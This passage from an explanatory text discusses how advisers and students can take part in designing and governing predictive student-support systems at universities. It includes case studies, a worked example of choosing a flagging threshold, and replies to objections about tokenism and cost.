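Students and advisers may disagree about who should be able to overrule the system. The UTS students asked whether they could see and correct data about themselves and find out why someone had contacted them. Some also feared that staff would edit data to fit their own opinions, and proposed that a panel check any changes. An adviser who wants to cancel a false flag quickly might find such a panel frustrating. A compromise would be to let her cancel the flag at once but keep the original data.

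The conditions for withdrawing the system are easiest to agree on before launch, when the college has not yet built its routines around it. The agreement could set a review date, specify the results that would justify keeping the system, and name who decides. Without such an agreement, a college may keep renewing a contract simply because nobody has the job of asking whether the software helps.

### Two projects that involved advisers early

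Advisers at Utrecht University in the Netherlands asked for help after noticing that more students were falling behind schedule and that the delays were getting longer, according to the university's *Study advisors dashboard*. On average, only 69% of bachelor's students graduated within a year of the planned end of their course. The advisers wanted to reach students earlier, and the project's first task was to find out which facts predicted delay.

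Utrecht University's *Project page study advisors dashboard* describes how advisers made lists of students by hand, emailed them one by one and had to keep track of whom they had already spoken to. A shared list and a tool for sending group emails could solve much of this without any prediction. Asking advisers about their work first can therefore save a university from building a more complicated system than it needs.

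"Study delay" can mean different things to different people. In *How to responsibly deploy a predictive modelling dashboard for study advisors*, van Leeuwen, Goudriaan and Aksu (2024) examine a predictive dashboard project from the perspectives of various stakeholders. Suppose one student takes an extra year because she is running a student society, and another because he is ill. The model would label both as delayed. The first student may be annoyed to get a call about a delay she chose, while the second may need help urgently. A manager concerned about graduation figures may want staff to call both. An adviser could suggest asking students about planned delays before flagging them, and the data team could say whether the records would allow this.

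At Indiana University, researchers and advisers worked together to assess the predictions themselves. Fiorini, Sewell and colleagues describe the project in *An application of participatory action research in advising-focused learning analytics* (2018). In participatory action research, the people whose work is being studied help to carry out the research and use it to improve that work. The project had three main steps:

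1. The researchers developed algorithms to identify risk in students' course choices. One technique was matrix factorisation, which can estimate a student's grade in a course from the grades of students with similar records.
2. The team compared the algorithms' assessments with advisers' own assessments of how students would do in their courses, and compared both with the actual results.
3. The team asked what advisers knew about students' risk, sorted this knowledge into categories and looked for ways to improve the model.

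The third step is especially useful because it can show why advisers and the algorithm disagree, as well as how often. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a student will get a B in chemistry, the adviser predicts a D because the student works nights, and the student gets a D. One such case proves little, but if advisers often mention night work and are usually right, the team has found relevant information that the model lacks. The team can then discuss whether to collect that information or leave advisers to account for it.

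The paper concludes that this kind of collaboration can help universities use analytics constructively. It does not compare the resulting model with one built without advisers, so it provides stronger evidence that the method is workable than that it improves predictions or helps students.

The idea was still current at Indiana eight years later, when Fiorini and colleagues put it first among their principles for the Indianapolis system. They wrote that the people who will use the analytics should help develop the models and judge their quality from the outset. The campus still does not tell advisers why the model flags a student, so involving them early has not settled how much they should know.

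### One session on choosing a threshold

For example, six advisers, two students and a data analyst at the invented university of 10,000 students meet for two hours to set a threshold. Managers have set aside 300 staff hours for contacting students before the course withdrawal deadline. The analyst brings the expected numbers of false alarms and missed students at two thresholds. The advisers estimate that a call takes 15 minutes, including failed attempts and notes, and that one student in five will need a half-hour meeting afterwards.

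| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 1,950 | 850 |
| Flagged students who would leave | 600 | 400 |
| False alarms | 1,350 | 450 |
| Missed students | 400 | 600 |
| Hours for calls | 487.5 | 212.5 |
| Hours for meetings | 195 | 85 |
| Total hours | 682.5 | 297.5 |

Following up with every student flagged at the lower threshold would take more than twice the time available. Staff would reach about 860 students, and nearly 1,100 others would be flagged but get no follow-up. The group therefore prefers the higher threshold.

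One adviser objects that the shorter list gives up on 200 students who would leave. The analyst calculates that reaching them would take another 385 hours, or nearly two hours for each leaver, compared with about 45 minutes on the shorter list. Managers still do not know how many students would stay because of the contact, so the group asks staff to record what help each student gets.

The plan also leaves only two and a half hours for students the system misses who ask for help themselves or are referred by a tutor. The group decides to drop the 100 lowest-scoring students from the call list. This frees 35 hours, enough for 70 half-hour meetings with students the system did not flag.

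The group then discusses the call itself. A student says she never answers unknown numbers, so the group decides to email students the caller's name the day before. An adviser points out that students on placement always look inactive, and the analyst agrees to remove them from the list. The group agrees to meet again after one term and to stop the calls if advisers find that more than 70% of the flags were unnecessary.

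The analyst could have done the arithmetic alone, but probably would not have known how long a call takes or that the placement students would cause false alarms. The advisers' estimates could be wrong, so the university should time some of the calls. If managers can change the plan afterwards without explaining why, they have only consulted the group, however much work it did.

### Does participation improve results?

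The best-known test of a co-designed tool involved smart glasses that Kenneth Holstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed with schoolteachers. Teachers wear the glasses while pupils practise mathematics with tutoring software, and see symbols above pupils' heads that show, for example, who is stuck or misusing the software's hints.

Holstein's team then ran an experiment with nearly 300 pupils in 18 classes. Some teachers had no glasses, some had a simpler version for monitoring pupils, and some had the full version. Pupils learned more when their teachers had the full version, and the gap between pupils with stronger and weaker prior knowledge seemed to narrow.

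This is good evidence that a tool designed with teachers can help pupils. It does not show that the teachers' involvement made the difference, because the experiment did not test similar glasses designed by engineers alone. Classroom teaching also differs from advising, because a teacher can help a stuck pupil within seconds, whereas an adviser may need a week to reach a student and cannot solve a debt problem in one conversation.

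The same difficulty applies to dashboards for advisers. The designers of *LADA* worked with advisers through several brainstorming sessions and successive mock-ups, but they tested the finished dashboard against the universities' usual tools. Advisers considered more plans with *LADA*, which may have been because of their colleagues' ideas, the predictions or a more convenient screen. In *Multi-institutional Positioning Test Feedback Dashboard for Aspiring Students*, Broos, Verbert and colleagues also involved advisers closely in designing and evaluating a dashboard for 337 prospective science and engineering students in Flanders.

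Designers do not usually seem to involve advisers and students. Liaqat, Axtell and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Inquiry, Participatory Design, and Learning Analytics*, write that designers generally based their early requirements on previous research, theory and existing practice. Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2024) reviewed 108 papers for *Human-centred learning analytics and AI in education* and found that end users had limited involvement in the actual design. They recommend involving people, particularly students, in all phases. Because the review covered work meant to be human-centred, end users may well be less involved in designing ordinary commercial products.

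No published study seems to have compared student outcomes under support systems designed with and without the participation of advisers and students. A university could test part of the question by letting a random half of its departments choose their own threshold for flagging students and their own follow-up, while the others used a central plan with the same model and staff hours. If students did equally well in both groups, the university should stop claiming that participation improves retention, though it might still be worthwhile because people have a right to influence systems that affect them.

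### Objections and replies

Participation can be tokenism, making a decision look shared after managers have already made it. Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, argues that the Sydney forum's selection process and rules removed real conflict, so the results would mostly be what the organisers wanted. Some features of the forum support him. The organisers set a question about how UTS should use these systems, and the coordinator was one of the expert witnesses. The staff union and the Students' Association could have proposed witnesses but were busy with other campaigns.

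Still, the group proposed a rule that would let staff and students outvote managers on purchases, which managers are unlikely to have wanted. What UTS did with that proposal is a better test of tokenism than how the discussion went. A university can make this easy to check by publishing its answer to every recommendation, with reasons. UTS partly did this in 2023, when it printed staff replies beside the risks that students had identified, which let readers see that several replies only pointed to existing policies.

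Participatory design also takes time, often from people who are already busy. UTS paid 15 students and casual tutors for 17 hours each. A salaried adviser could hold 51 twenty-minute student meetings in that time, so paying her is not enough. Her college also needs to reduce her other work or pay a colleague to cover it. Shorter events achieve less. The 2023 workshop took four hours of each student's time, including preparation, and UTS acknowledges that this was too short to explore the students' disagreements in depth.

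Volunteers are rarely typical of the people a system will affect. The Sydney forum had a carefully selected mix of disciplines and backgrounds, but everyone in it had chosen to apply. Students who have stopped coming to class are the least likely to join a workshop, even though early-warning systems are mainly meant for them. A university could partly make up for this by paying some of the students flagged last year for short interviews at times that suit them, and by including students who left before finishing.

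A small group can find problems even if it cannot measure how common they are. If a problem affects 10% of students, a random group of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects 1%, the chance is 18%. Workshops are therefore good for finding common problems with a design, but a university also needs complaints, surveys and outcome data to find the rare ones.

The hardest objection to answer is that participants usually cannot refuse the system. If a university has already signed a five-year contract, advisers and students can improve the wording of emails but cannot decide that the money would be better spent on more advisers. The Sydney group proposes a majority vote before purchase, which would solve this. However, a panel could reject a tool that would have helped students not represented on it. Advisers might also vote against a useful tool because it would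 make their work easier to monitor.

A limited trial would reduce both risks. The panel would first vote on whether to allow a one-year trial and agree on what results would justify continuing. After the trial, it would vote again with evidence from the university's own students. The contract must let the university leave after a year without a large penalty, so that the panel can still choose to stop. Advisers and students therefore need to be involved before anyone signs it.
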